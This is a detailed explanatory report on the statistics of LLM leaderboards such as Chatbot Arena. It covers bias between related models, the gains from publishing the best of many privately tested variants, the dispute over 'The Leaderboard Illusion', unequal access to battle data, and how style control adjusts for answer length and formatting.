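Bakshi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they tested the correlation model on their own data. It barely improved predictions overall and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of models it had not seen together. Adding six parameters for family relations between models helped more than the correlation model's hundreds of extra parameters, and brought its predictions for the 2023–24 votes roughly level with those from Bakshi and colleagues' own much smaller correction.

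### How far the order moves

The small correction uses those six parameters. For each of the three relations, one multiplies the score gap and another multiplies the chance of a tie. The correction reduced average log loss by only about 0.1%, and the tie parameters alone achieved nearly all of that. But the gap multipliers did improve the predicted odds between related models. In held-out votes, plain scores put those odds about 9% too close to even, and the multipliers cut the error to about 4%.

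The correction hardly changed the leaderboard. The corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original. Scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no model changed places with a close relative. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, so relatives have little influence on most scores. Ameli and colleagues' 30 statistical models also produced similar rankings. Any two ordered at least 98% of language model pairs the same way, and most of the disagreement was low on the board.

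By contrast, a correction based on how similar the answers were, rather than on family relations, moved some models in the 2025 data by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models'. A shift of that size would matter at the top of the current leaderboard, where scores are close.

### The step from one version to the next

Suppose a new version scores 20 points above its predecessor on a board that leaves out ties. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will win 52.9% of their decisive battles. A multiplier of 1.37 raises the effective gap to 27 points and the prediction to 53.9%. On Arena's ordinary board, where ties count as half-wins, the multiplier is 1.19, which raises the effective gap from 20 points to 24 and the predicted share of the votes from 52.9% to 53.4%.

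Telling a 53.9% win rate from 52.9% would take about 9,000 decisive battles between the two versions. For a single new model with a few thousand votes, the seven-point difference is smaller than the random error in the gap. Unlike random error, though, it makes the new version's advantage over its predecessor look too small at every release.

Collecting more leaderboard votes doesn't remove the bias. Bakshi and colleagues simulated votes for 66 pairs of related models, treating their fitted multipliers as true. With 3,000 votes against unrelated opponents, the estimated win rate of the new model over the old one was typically off by 2.7 percentage points, nearly all of it bias. About 260 direct votes between the two models gave a similar error. A company that wants to know whether users prefer its new version should therefore compare it directly with the old one.

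The factor of 1.37 should not be used as a fixed correction. Bakshi and colleagues learned the multipliers from older votes and applied them unchanged to newer models. The multipliers overcorrected, and any gain in predicting winners was too small to establish. For version pairs in the 2025 data, the best multiplier on scores from unrelated opponents was 1.12, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.94. With a multiplier of 1.12, the 20-point gap corresponds to 22 points head to head.

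Because of the bias, equal steps in a progress series don't always reflect equal preferences. Suppose a new version from the leading company raises the frontier series by 20 points, and an unrelated rival later raises it by another 20. Each model's score is 20 points above its predecessor's, but in direct comparisons users would prefer the first model to its predecessor by a wider margin. The leaderboard score is still the right measure of strength against the whole field.

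The difference between the two measures grows when someone adds up gains across versions. Over ten successive versions, each 20 points above the last, the board shows a rise of 200 points. Ten head-to-head tests, each with a multiplier of 1.37, would add up to 274 points. If the first and last models were only distantly related, with a multiplier of 1.12, a direct match between them would show a gap of 224 points.

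## Private testing before release and publication of the best variant

Near the end of development, a company usually has several candidates for its next model. They share a base model but differ in their final training, and each does slightly better than the others on some tasks. Arena lets companies enter these candidates in battles under aliases before release. It publishes a candidate's score only if the company makes that model available to the public.

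Best-of-N selection means testing N private variants and publishing only the one with the highest score. This makes a new version look too strong against every other model, unlike the head-to-head bias between related models, which makes it look too weak against its predecessor. Arena's confidence intervals do not account for best-of-N selection.

### What the best of N variants gains

If the measured scores of N variants are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest score is on average c(N) × s above the mean, where c(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

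| Variants tested (N) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(N) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.25 |

Each additional variant adds less to the gain. The second adds 0.56 s, while going from 27 variants to 50 adds only 0.25 s.

Scores within a family differ because voters may really prefer some variants to others and because each score includes random error from the votes. If the real strengths have a standard deviation of r and each score has a standard error of e, then the standard deviation of the scores, s, satisfies s² = r² + e².

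When the variants are identical, r is zero and the whole gain is luck. The approximation e ≈ 347/√n, with n votes for each variant, gives the average number of points by which the winner's score is too high:

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

Ties lower these figures by 10% to 20%. The winner's confidence interval does not account for selecting the best of several variants. Each variant has a 2.5% chance of an interval that lies wholly above its true score. With 27 identical variants, the chance that the highest-scoring one avoids this is 0.975²⁷, so its published "95%" interval contains the true score only about half the time.

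When the variants differ in quality, the winner's expected lead over the family's average divides between quality and luck in the ratio of r² to e². With 27 variants, a real spread of 10 points and 3,000 votes per variant, the winner should stand about 24 points above the average, of which 17 points are real and 7 are luck. Luck contributes less here than among identical variants (13 points) because which variant wins now depends in large part on real differences.

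The luck in the earlier votes doesn't carry over to new ones, so the lucky part of the score disappears in a new sample. The real part remains because the company has found a variant that Arena's users do prefer.

### The private variants of early 2025

Arena's public data leave out battles with private variants, so outsiders knew little about how many there were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined several sources covering two million battles, 243 public models and 42 model providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after one of those models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals did.

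"The Leaderboard Illusion" draws on about 5,800 battles collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, in which the anonymous models were asked who had made them. A model that kept naming the same company was attributed to that company. The paper reports 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Amazon was also among the heaviest users of private testing, the startup Reka had one variant, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 variants on Arena's vision leaderboard.

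A model can name the wrong maker, so the counts are approximate. The period also coincided with the run-up to Llama 4, which may exaggerate the difference between Meta and companies that had no large release coming.

Singh and colleagues suspect companies were privately testing several variants even earlier. Google's experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model retook the lead a day later. They argue that no company develops a new model in a week, so Google must have been testing several at once. This is plausible, although a company can also revise the final training of an existing model fairly quickly.

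*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing as an unstated privilege for a few companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could test as many variants as the system could handle. It says LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times the number for xAI or OpenAI.

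That figure weakens the charge that Arena turned smaller companies away. But the organisers promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that every company may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. A company that didn't know it could enter ten variants got no benefit from having the same formal right as Meta.

### How large the gain is

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the highest score as the number of variants rose from 0 to 50. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the body of the paper. The same simulation can't produce both results, because the gain should be larger with 20 variants than with 10.

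By the formula, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a spread s of 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of 27. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier draft, since LMArena disputes a gain of "100+ points" and refers to the numbers in "the original plot". The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not state the size of the gain.

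LMArena objected that the simulation's spread, s, was chosen arbitrarily rather than measured on Arena. The objection is sound, because c(N) is fixed mathematically and the rest of the result depends on s. LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 14 points, or 11.5 if 35% of battles end in ties, so LMArena's figure of 11 points appears to reflect luck alone.

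An independent calculation supports this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, resampled 4,676 Arena battles, with a median of 163 votes per model, and found that luck would give the best of 27 variants an extra 45 points. At 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch according to Messing, the projected gain falls to 10 points. The formula with 35% ties gives 44 and 9.5 points, respectively.

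Messing also estimated the gain on a leaderboard that replaces the voters with a single AI judge using one fixed prompt. The gain was 56 points in the small sample and still 41 points at 3,464 votes. The judge has the same habits in every battle, so adding battles does not average them out. Having many human voters helps with this kind of error.

Most of the gain in the simulation by Singh and colleagues would have to come from real differences between the variants. With 1,000 votes for each variant, a spread of 27 points implies that about 8 of the 50 points gained are luck, and a spread of 65 implies that about 3 of the 100 are. The two sides were largely measuring different things, because the organisers' figure covered only luck, while their critics' figure also included the benefit of choosing from a varied family.

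LMArena concluded that any sizeable boost must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a good answer for someone choosing a model to use, since the published variant is the one voters liked best, but it is weaker for someone comparing companies. In Singh and colleagues' second simulation, a weaker family overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family had several entries.

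Luck alone can put a company that tests many variants above a company with a better model. Suppose company A's variants are all 10 points worse than company B's only entry. If A tests ten identical variants with 1,000 votes each, its best score will on average be 17 points too high, so A will probably rank above B at first. If A's variants also differ in quality, some of its advantage will last. The leaderboard then compares A's best candidate with a typical one from B, so the difference in their scores partly reflects how many candidates each company tested.

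### Two tests with real voters

Singh and colleagues also tested variants on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under two names without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One scored 1,052 (+21/−22) and the other 1,069 (+19/−23), with four other models ranked between them.

The gap is 17 points, or 1.1 times its standard error, with a margin of error of about 30 points. Two identical models would differ by at least this much in about one comparison in four. LMArena replied, correctly, that the intervals overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. This supports Singh and colleagues' argument, because a company that published only the higher score would have gained from that noise. The higher score was 8.5 points above the pair's average, close to the 6 points that the formula predicts for the best of two.

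In the other test they submitted two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere's internal tests had rated as strong final candidates. These scored 1,097 (+29/−25) and 1,059 (+18/−23), with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 34, although the two intervals overlap slightly here too. The gap is 2.2 times its standard error, so two equally strong models would differ this much by chance about once in 35 comparisons.

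So Arena's users probably did see a difference between the two candidates, which supports the organisers' view that testing finds better models. But the evidence is not strong. Singh and colleagues describe the figures as "the extreme ends of the scores obtained", and if that means the widest gap seen during the test, the calculation overstates the evidence for a difference.

A gap of 38 points between two scores corresponds to a standard deviation of 27, the same spread that the 50-point simulation requires. After allowing for vote noise, the standard deviation of the true scores would be about 24. A single pair can't establish the typical spread among a company's candidates, but it shows that the simulation's lower figure is not absurd.

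### The rules since September 2025

Singh and colleagues' two main recommendations about private testing were that Arena permanently publish every variant's score and set a stated limit on how many variants a company can test at once, for example three. Arena adopted neither recommendation. In their reply, the organisers instead planned to mark a score as "provisional" when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep the mark until the model had 2,000 new votes after release.

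The policy that LMArena (2025) published on 8 September explicitly allows every company to test multiple variants, subject to capacity. Each variant stays in battles under its own alias until it has at least 1,000 votes or the company withdraws it. Arena then gives the company the results privately. If the company releases the model, its score is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. This rule now covers every model tested before release, not only those from large batches, but the policy no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

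The policy also requires at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models. Private variants could therefore appear in up to 80% of battles. Testing 27 variants uses at least 27,000 votes if each reaches the 1,000-vote minimum, and most of those votes are on models that the public will never see.

The tag appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September 2025. Arena recorded no change to the tag and no new limit on private variants in its changelog through 26 October 2026.

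### What happens to the early votes

LMArena's policy doesn't specify whether a model keeps its pre-release votes. Any lucky boost to its score from those votes would disappear immediately if LMArena dropped them, but would only fade gradually if it pooled them with the new votes.

The organisers probably pool votes from private testing with votes cast after release. In their 2025 reply, they wrote that the bias shrinks as new votes accumulate, as it would if those votes diluted the earlier ones. They also described listing models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the first published score did include early votes.

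Gemini 4 Argon was probably also tested privately before release. According to 9to5Google, Arena added it to its text board on 30 September 2026, the day Google announced it. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed, and Argon had 4,892 by 12 October. If all of those had come after the announcement, it would have averaged about 400 a day, too slow a rate to reach 1,000 on the first day.

Arena can discard old votes. On 12 July 2026, about a month after first listing Claude Fable 5, it recalculated the model's scores on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes from 1 July onward. Arena gave no reason in the changelog. It announced the cut as a change for one model, which suggests that it normally keeps earlier votes.

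Under pooling, the luck shrinks in proportion to the share of early votes. With n₀ votes before release and n₁ after it, an initial error of L becomes

L × n₀/(n₀ + n₁).

The table applies this to the best of 27 identical variants, each with 3,000 votes before release. The calculation weights early and late votes equally and ignores ties.

| Fresh votes | Luck left in the pooled score | Pooled 95% interval | 95% interval from fresh votes alone |
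|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | ±12.4 | none |
| 2,000 | 7.6 | ±9.6 | ±15.2 |
| 6,000 | 4.2 | ±7.2 | ±8.8 |
| 27,000 | 1.3 | ±3.9 | ±4.1 |

Arena first proposed removing the mark after 2,000 new votes. At that point, 60% of the gain from luck would still be in the score. That is 7.6 points, about as large as the gap between first and second place in November 2026. After 27,000 new votes, the gain is too small to matter.

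Dropping the early votes widens the interval but gives a better estimate in this example. After 2,000 fresh votes, the typical error, counting both bias and random error, is 7.8 points if Arena uses those votes alone and 8.4 if it pools them with the early votes. If a company tested only one variant, pooling would be better because there would be no selection to correct. The best rule therefore depends on the number of variants tested, which Arena does not publish.

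### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers who don't know how many private variants a company tested can instead ask how many it could have tested before its published lead over a rival stopped being statistically convincing. Yang and Chen (2026) take this approach in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*

In October 2026, Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 18 points, which was 2.9 times the standard error of the lead. A single model no better than Opus 5.5 would get a lead this large about once in 600 tries. If Google had tested N such models independently, the chance that at least one of them would do so is roughly N in 600, which reaches the usual 5% threshold at about N = 30. The true N is a little higher, because all the variants would be compared with the same Opus score and would share its error. Argon's lead could therefore still be statistically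 significant even if Google had tested as many variants as Meta did in 2025.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon in November was smaller than the margin of error on Carbon's own score, so publishing the best of even a few privately tested variants could account for it.

How much the best variant gains from luck also depends on how similar the variants' errors are. Yang and Chen studied leaderboards that give all models the same fixed questions, where related models tend to get the same questions wrong. If the variants' scores have a correlation of ρ, this gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.56, one of their illustrative values, the best of 27 variants gains 1.3 standard errors instead of 2.0, about as much as the best of seven independent variants. By Yang and Chen's own measure, the lead needed to pass a 5% test, 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent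 ones.

The scores of Arena's variants are probably closer to independent, because each variant is tested with different prompts, voters and opponents. Something that affects all the variants, such as a week of unusual visitors, raises or lowers their scores together and doesn't help the company choose between them.

Hidden selection often matters less than ordinary noise. Yang and Chen checked 394 gaps between neighbouring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their results on fixed tests. Even with no allowance for selection, 391 of the gaps were too small to be convincing. One of the other three was the top model's lead, which under their basic assumptions would have remained convincing with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

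They suggest that a leaderboard's operator ask each company how many candidates it tested and for a record of how it fixed its list of them before seeing any results. The operator could then publish a curve showing how many hidden variants a lead would survive at each assumed correlation between them. The record matters because their method doesn't cover a company that uses one round of votes to design the next round of variants. That company is training toward the leaderboard, and fresh votes from the same users will not remove the gain.

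### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 model Maverick had reached second place on Arena. But the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the model Meta had released for download. Arena's organisers said publicly that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. When they later added the released version, it ranked about thirty places lower.

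Luck in choosing among 27 variants can't explain such a large fall. With a few thousand votes per variant, this luck adds 10 to 13 points, while the top fifteen models alone span 34 points even on the crowded board of November 2026. The experimental version probably earned most of its score, in the sense that Arena's users did prefer it, but the public could not download that version.

The remedy is to check that the listed model is the released one. Under the September 2025 policy, the leaderboard lists only models available through open weights, a public API or a public service. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to match the one behind a company's public API. Outsiders still have no direct way to check this for models that run only on a company's own computers.

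### Who gets the battles and the data

Each battle also gives the company behind a model a real user's prompt, and sometimes the vote. Singh and colleagues estimated how these data were divided:

- OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%.
- All proprietary models together received 61.4%.
- The 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7%.
- The 41 fully open-source models, whose makers also release more of what went into them, received 8.9%.

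LMArena objected to an earlier claim that open models had only 8.8% of the data, because that figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. LMArena's own figure for all open models was 40.9%. In the later version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so little of this disagreement remains.

The gap in data between developers is much larger than the gap between the average proprietary and open model. Of the 243 public models, 124 were open. If the other 119 were proprietary, each received 0.52% of the data on average, 1.7 times the 0.31% for each open model. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories such as the Allen Institute and Stanford.

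Several of Arena's practices produced this difference. Arena shows strong models more often, which the organisers defend as better for users. On their busiest days, models from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's never exceeded 3.3%. Testing more private variants also brings in more data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Arena had also stopped showing 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, which ended data collection from those models. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to that model, whereas one whose model runs on another company's computers could request only 20% of the data.

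Arena reweights battles, so unequal numbers of them do not by themselves bias the scores. But a company could use the prompts from its battles to prepare for later votes. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 one-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. In January, 7.3% of the December prompts reappeared word for word, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

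Arena has since reduced the advantage of preparing answers to common prompts. In July 2025 it strengthened a filter that identifies the most frequent 0.5% of prompts and limits the number of votes kept on each, which removes about 10% of all votes. The filter doesn't affect companies that learn from the general mix of topics and languages, which changes slowly enough to stay useful from one month to the next.

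### Training on Arena's data

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. The training runs differed only in their data. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of it, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users.

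| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. On the scale of Arena scores, that is a change from a 205-point deficit to an almost even match. Even with only 500 prompts, random error can't explain a change of that size. Accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve. The decline at 70% is about as large as random error would produce, while the decline at 30% is probably real but small.

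LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on Arena. The objection is correct, and the 205 points should not be read as a rise on the leaderboard that a company could get by training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but a high correlation across many ordinary models doesn't guarantee that the two will agree about a model trained on Arena's data.

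Singh and colleagues interpret the difference between the two tests as overfitting, meaning that the model learned the peculiarities of Arena rather than general skills. The MMLU results give only limited support for this. Models acquire the knowledge needed for multiple-choice questions mostly in pretraining, so a short round of training on conversations might leave that knowledge unchanged while making the model much better at answering people's questions. A test on conversations from a different group of users would have better distinguished overfitting from a general improvement in conversation.

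The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on its Arena data to raise its score, though Singh and colleagues think this is likely, given how much a high rank is worth. They consider their result a lower bound because they didn't try to find the best settings and had far less data than the largest companies.

A third possible explanation for the same numbers is that training on Arena conversations can teach a model the style of winning answers, including their length and use of headings and lists. Win rates cannot distinguish this from better content.

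## Response length and formatting

Arena's users have tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings, bold phrases and lists, so a model can win votes by writing this way without being more accurate. A model that habitually does so gains a few extra votes in every hundred. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit attributes these votes to the model's strength, because strength is the only factor it includes.

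Style control adds answer length and formatting to the fit, so that they can explain some of the wins instead.

### Separating length from strength

Suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 battles, and A's answer is longer in 800 of them. A wins 60% of those 800, but only 45% of the 200 in which B's answer is longer. Overall, A wins 570 battles, so the ordinary fit puts A 49 points ahead.

A fit with style control has two unknowns, the gap in strength and the effect of having the longer answer. In log-odds, the votes require

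gap + length effect = ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.405

gap − length effect = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201.

The gap is therefore 0.102, or 18 Arena points, and the length effect is 0.303, or 53 points. With a controlled lead of 18 points, A should win 52.6% of battles in which the two answers are equally long. The other 31 points of A's plain lead come from A writing the longer answer far more often than B does.

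With more models and features, the same relation holds approximately:

plain score ≈ controlled score + coefficient × the model's average advantage in that feature.

In the example, A's average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and 0.6 × 53 is about 32 points.

The calculation works only because A sometimes writes the shorter answer. If it never did, we couldn't tell from the votes how much of A's win rate came from length and how much from the model's strength. Arena can get round this by estimating the effect of length from other pairs of models, but it then has to assume that voters reward length in A's answers as much as in other models' answers.

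### The full model and its coefficients

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* set out the method in August 2024. It uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Models mark the last three in Markdown, a simple notation that the site displays as formatting. The fit is

ln(odds that A beats B) = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

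where the β's are the models' strengths, the z's are the differences between the two answers in the four features, and the γ's are the style coefficients. A computer finds the β's and γ's together, as the values that make the votes most probable. Arena's later corrections for the left-hand position and for models from the same company work in the same way.

Each difference is relative to the total. If the two answers have f_A and f_B tokens, then

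z = (f_A − f_B)/(f_A + f_B),

which LMSYS then normalises, presumably by dividing by the standard deviation. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before this step, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The formula behaves oddly for formatting. An answer with one header against an answer with none gets the maximum value of 1, and so does an answer with ten headers against none.

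LMSYS reported the coefficients for three versions of the fit.

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Multiplying a coefficient by 174 converts it to Arena points. If z has a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival has a 43-point advantage (0.249 × 174) and wins 56% of the time. The same difference in lists gives a 5-point advantage.

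LMSYS concluded that length was the most important style factor and that formatting mattered less. The table supports this, but it also shows that length and formatting are correlated. Longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold phrases, so when LMSYS left length out, the formatting coefficients included some of its effect and were two to four times as large.

### What changed in August 2024

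The post opened with a ranking that many Arena users had questioned. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people found better in practice. Style control separated the two models' ranks. LMSYS also reported ranks for a subset of hard prompts.

| Model | Plain rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled | Hard prompts, plain → both controlled |
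|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS wrote that Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose "substantially" with style control, but its overall rank did not change. It gained ground because three of the five models sharing sixth place under the ranking rule of the time fell behind it.

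Although length had the largest coefficient, controlling for formatting alone changed several models' ranks more, because a model's rank depends on the style of its answers as well as on the coefficient. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled only for length and eight when it controlled only for formatting, which suggests that Opus lost votes mainly because its answers had little formatting rather than because they were short.

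### From an option to the default

Style control began as an alternative view of the leaderboard. A copy of the text leaderboard on Hugging Face lists the plain rank first and the style-controlled rank in a second column. xAI's Grok-3-Preview-02-24 is joint first in the plain ranking and third with style control. Because the copy includes that model, it must date from late February 2025 or later.

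By August 2025 style control had become the default. On 26 August Arena announced that its new search board, for models that look things up online, would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, because style had different effects in search and Arena wanted to study them. Arena would not have needed this exception unless style control was already the norm. The changelog begins on 14 July 2025 and records no such switch for text, so the text board probably changed between late February and mid-July 2025.

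The 2026 text leaderboard also appears to be style-controlled. In *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from Arena's published style-controlled data, and a maintainer updated that file in response.

The change of default creates a break in any series that joins the main scores from before and after it. A consistent comparison is still possible, because Arena publishes the history of its text, vision, search and document boards both with and without style control.

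A correction can also become less accurate if voters' tastes change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the style coefficients fairly stable between 17 April and 25 July 2025, even though the site moved to a new interface on 27 May. But 100 days of data can't show whether voters in 2023 and 2026 had the same taste for long answers.

Other boards make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, and reports strong preferences for longer and more formatted answers. Few people would object to removing the effect of loading time, which is unrelated to an answer's content, but the case for removing the effects of length and formatting is less clear.

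### French votes in 2026

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a preprint of 30 September 2026, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,113 French-language battles among 116 models. They dropped ties and measured each answer as the voter saw it, leaving out any conversation that followed the vote. They included emoji and code blocks alongside Arena's three kinds of formatting, and first fitted their statistical model without response length.

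The percentages below give the increase in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers. The point values are 400 × log₁₀ of the odds ratio.

| Feature | Fitted alone | In points | Five fitted together | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | 42 | +19.0% | 30 |
| Headers | +22.3% | 35 | +9.1% | 15 |
| Lists | +16.8% | 27 | +6.6% | 11 |
| Emoji | +8.8% | 15 | +3.5% | 6 |
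| Code blocks | +4.8% | 8 | +0.8% | 1 |

The effects of the five features add up to about 126 points when each is measured separately, but only about half that when they are fitted together, because answers with many headers also tend to have many lists and bold phrases. The votes show a clear preference for formatted answers, but it can't be divided reliably among the features.

The coefficient for bold is 30 points per standard deviation, with a 95% interval of 26 to 35. On Arena's text board of 18 November 2026, 28 points separated the first model from the tenth, and 5 points separated the first from the second. A consistent advantage of one standard deviation in bold text would therefore be worth about as many points as the gap between first and tenth place.

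Three things make that comparison less alarming. One standard deviation is the typical difference between two answers in a single battle, and a model's average advantage over all its opponents is usually smaller. Arena's default text score already controls for bold, so the 30 points indicate the size of the correction a leaderboard may be making, rather than an error in the current board. French voters also may not share the tastes of Arena's users.

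The coefficients from the two platforms can't be compared directly because Zilinskas and colleagues standardised the raw difference between the answers, while LMSYS used the relative difference.

### A correlation of 0.985 and dozens of changed places

Compar:IA's ratings with and without a control for formatting had a correlation of 0.985, but the change in rating was statistically significant for 87 of the 116 models (75%). With the control, Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th, Mistral Small 2603 fell from 9th to 33rd, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

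These results are compatible. A correlation measures agreement relative to the spread of all the ratings, and that spread is wide because a leaderboard includes both the best models and very weak ones. With a correlation of 0.985, the scatter around the line relating the two sets of ratings is about 17% of the ratings' standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 100 points, the scatter would be 17 points, enough to move a model past many neighbours on a crowded board. Both fits also use the same votes, so most of the random error cancels in the difference between a model's two ratings, and even small changes become statistically significant.

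Adding length and several measures of language reduced the coefficient for bold to 11%, or 18 points. The coefficient for length was 8.3%. In this larger fit, the correlation with the plain ratings fell to 0.931, and 36 models moved at least ten places.

Variety of vocabulary had the largest coefficient, 16.8%, among the measures that held up under different specifications. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, which is almost unrelated to answer length. LMSYS's four features do not include it. LMArena has also proposed controlling for emotional tone, after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. Controlling for any of these features means choosing what a rating should leave out, and each control changes the ranking.

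Voters' preference for longer answers also seems to level off. Among answers shorter than the median, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. A single length coefficient averages these effects, so it corrects too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

On 27 July 2026, turning on style control on Compar:IA's live board moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the controlled order more believable because they expect GPT-5.3 to be the stronger model, but that expectation comes from other evaluations and can't validate the correction by itself.

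### Whether style is a bias

LMSYS called response length a confounder because it affects votes and varies between models, so its effect looks like model strength. On this view, an answer should not score higher for saying the same thing in more words. A company can make its model more verbose with a small change to its final training, and the extra votes would not mean the model had become more capable.

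The opposite view is that length and layout are part of a good answer. A full explanation of a maths problem is longer than the bare result, and more useful to most people who ask. Headings help readers navigate a long answer. If stronger models write fuller and better organised answers, style control removes some of their real advantage.

The coefficients alone are not enough to choose between these views, because they are associations estimated from answers that differ in many ways at once. For example, refusals are usually short and unformatted, and they usually lose, so they would produce a positive coefficient for length even if no voter cared about length. A model may also write more on questions where it knows more. Giving each model its own score controls for stable differences between models, but not for differences between one model's good and bad answers.

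Formatting matters less to voters who have seen more of the models, which is some evidence for the confounder view. In battles with a single exchange, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, compared with only 3.1% in longer conversations. The figure for vocabulary, which voters notice only by reading, barely changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%. This pattern would be expected if bold text were a shortcut for voters who have little other information. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may have different questions or habits.

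The results by task type suggest instead that voters reward formatting where it is useful, which would be a judgement of quality. Bold text was associated with higher odds of winning in explanation, summarisation and advice, where a reader might want the main points to stand out. In translation, where there is little reason for emphasis, the estimate was negative but not distinguishable from zero. However, the task classification relied on keywords and left about a third of the prompts unclassified.

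Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the plain and style-controlled rankings with seven tests that involve no voters. The style-controlled ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven. If style control mainly removed bias, it should have agreed better. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the plain ranking and 0.703 for the style-controlled one. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlations were 0.753 for the plain ranking and 0.741 for the style-controlled one.

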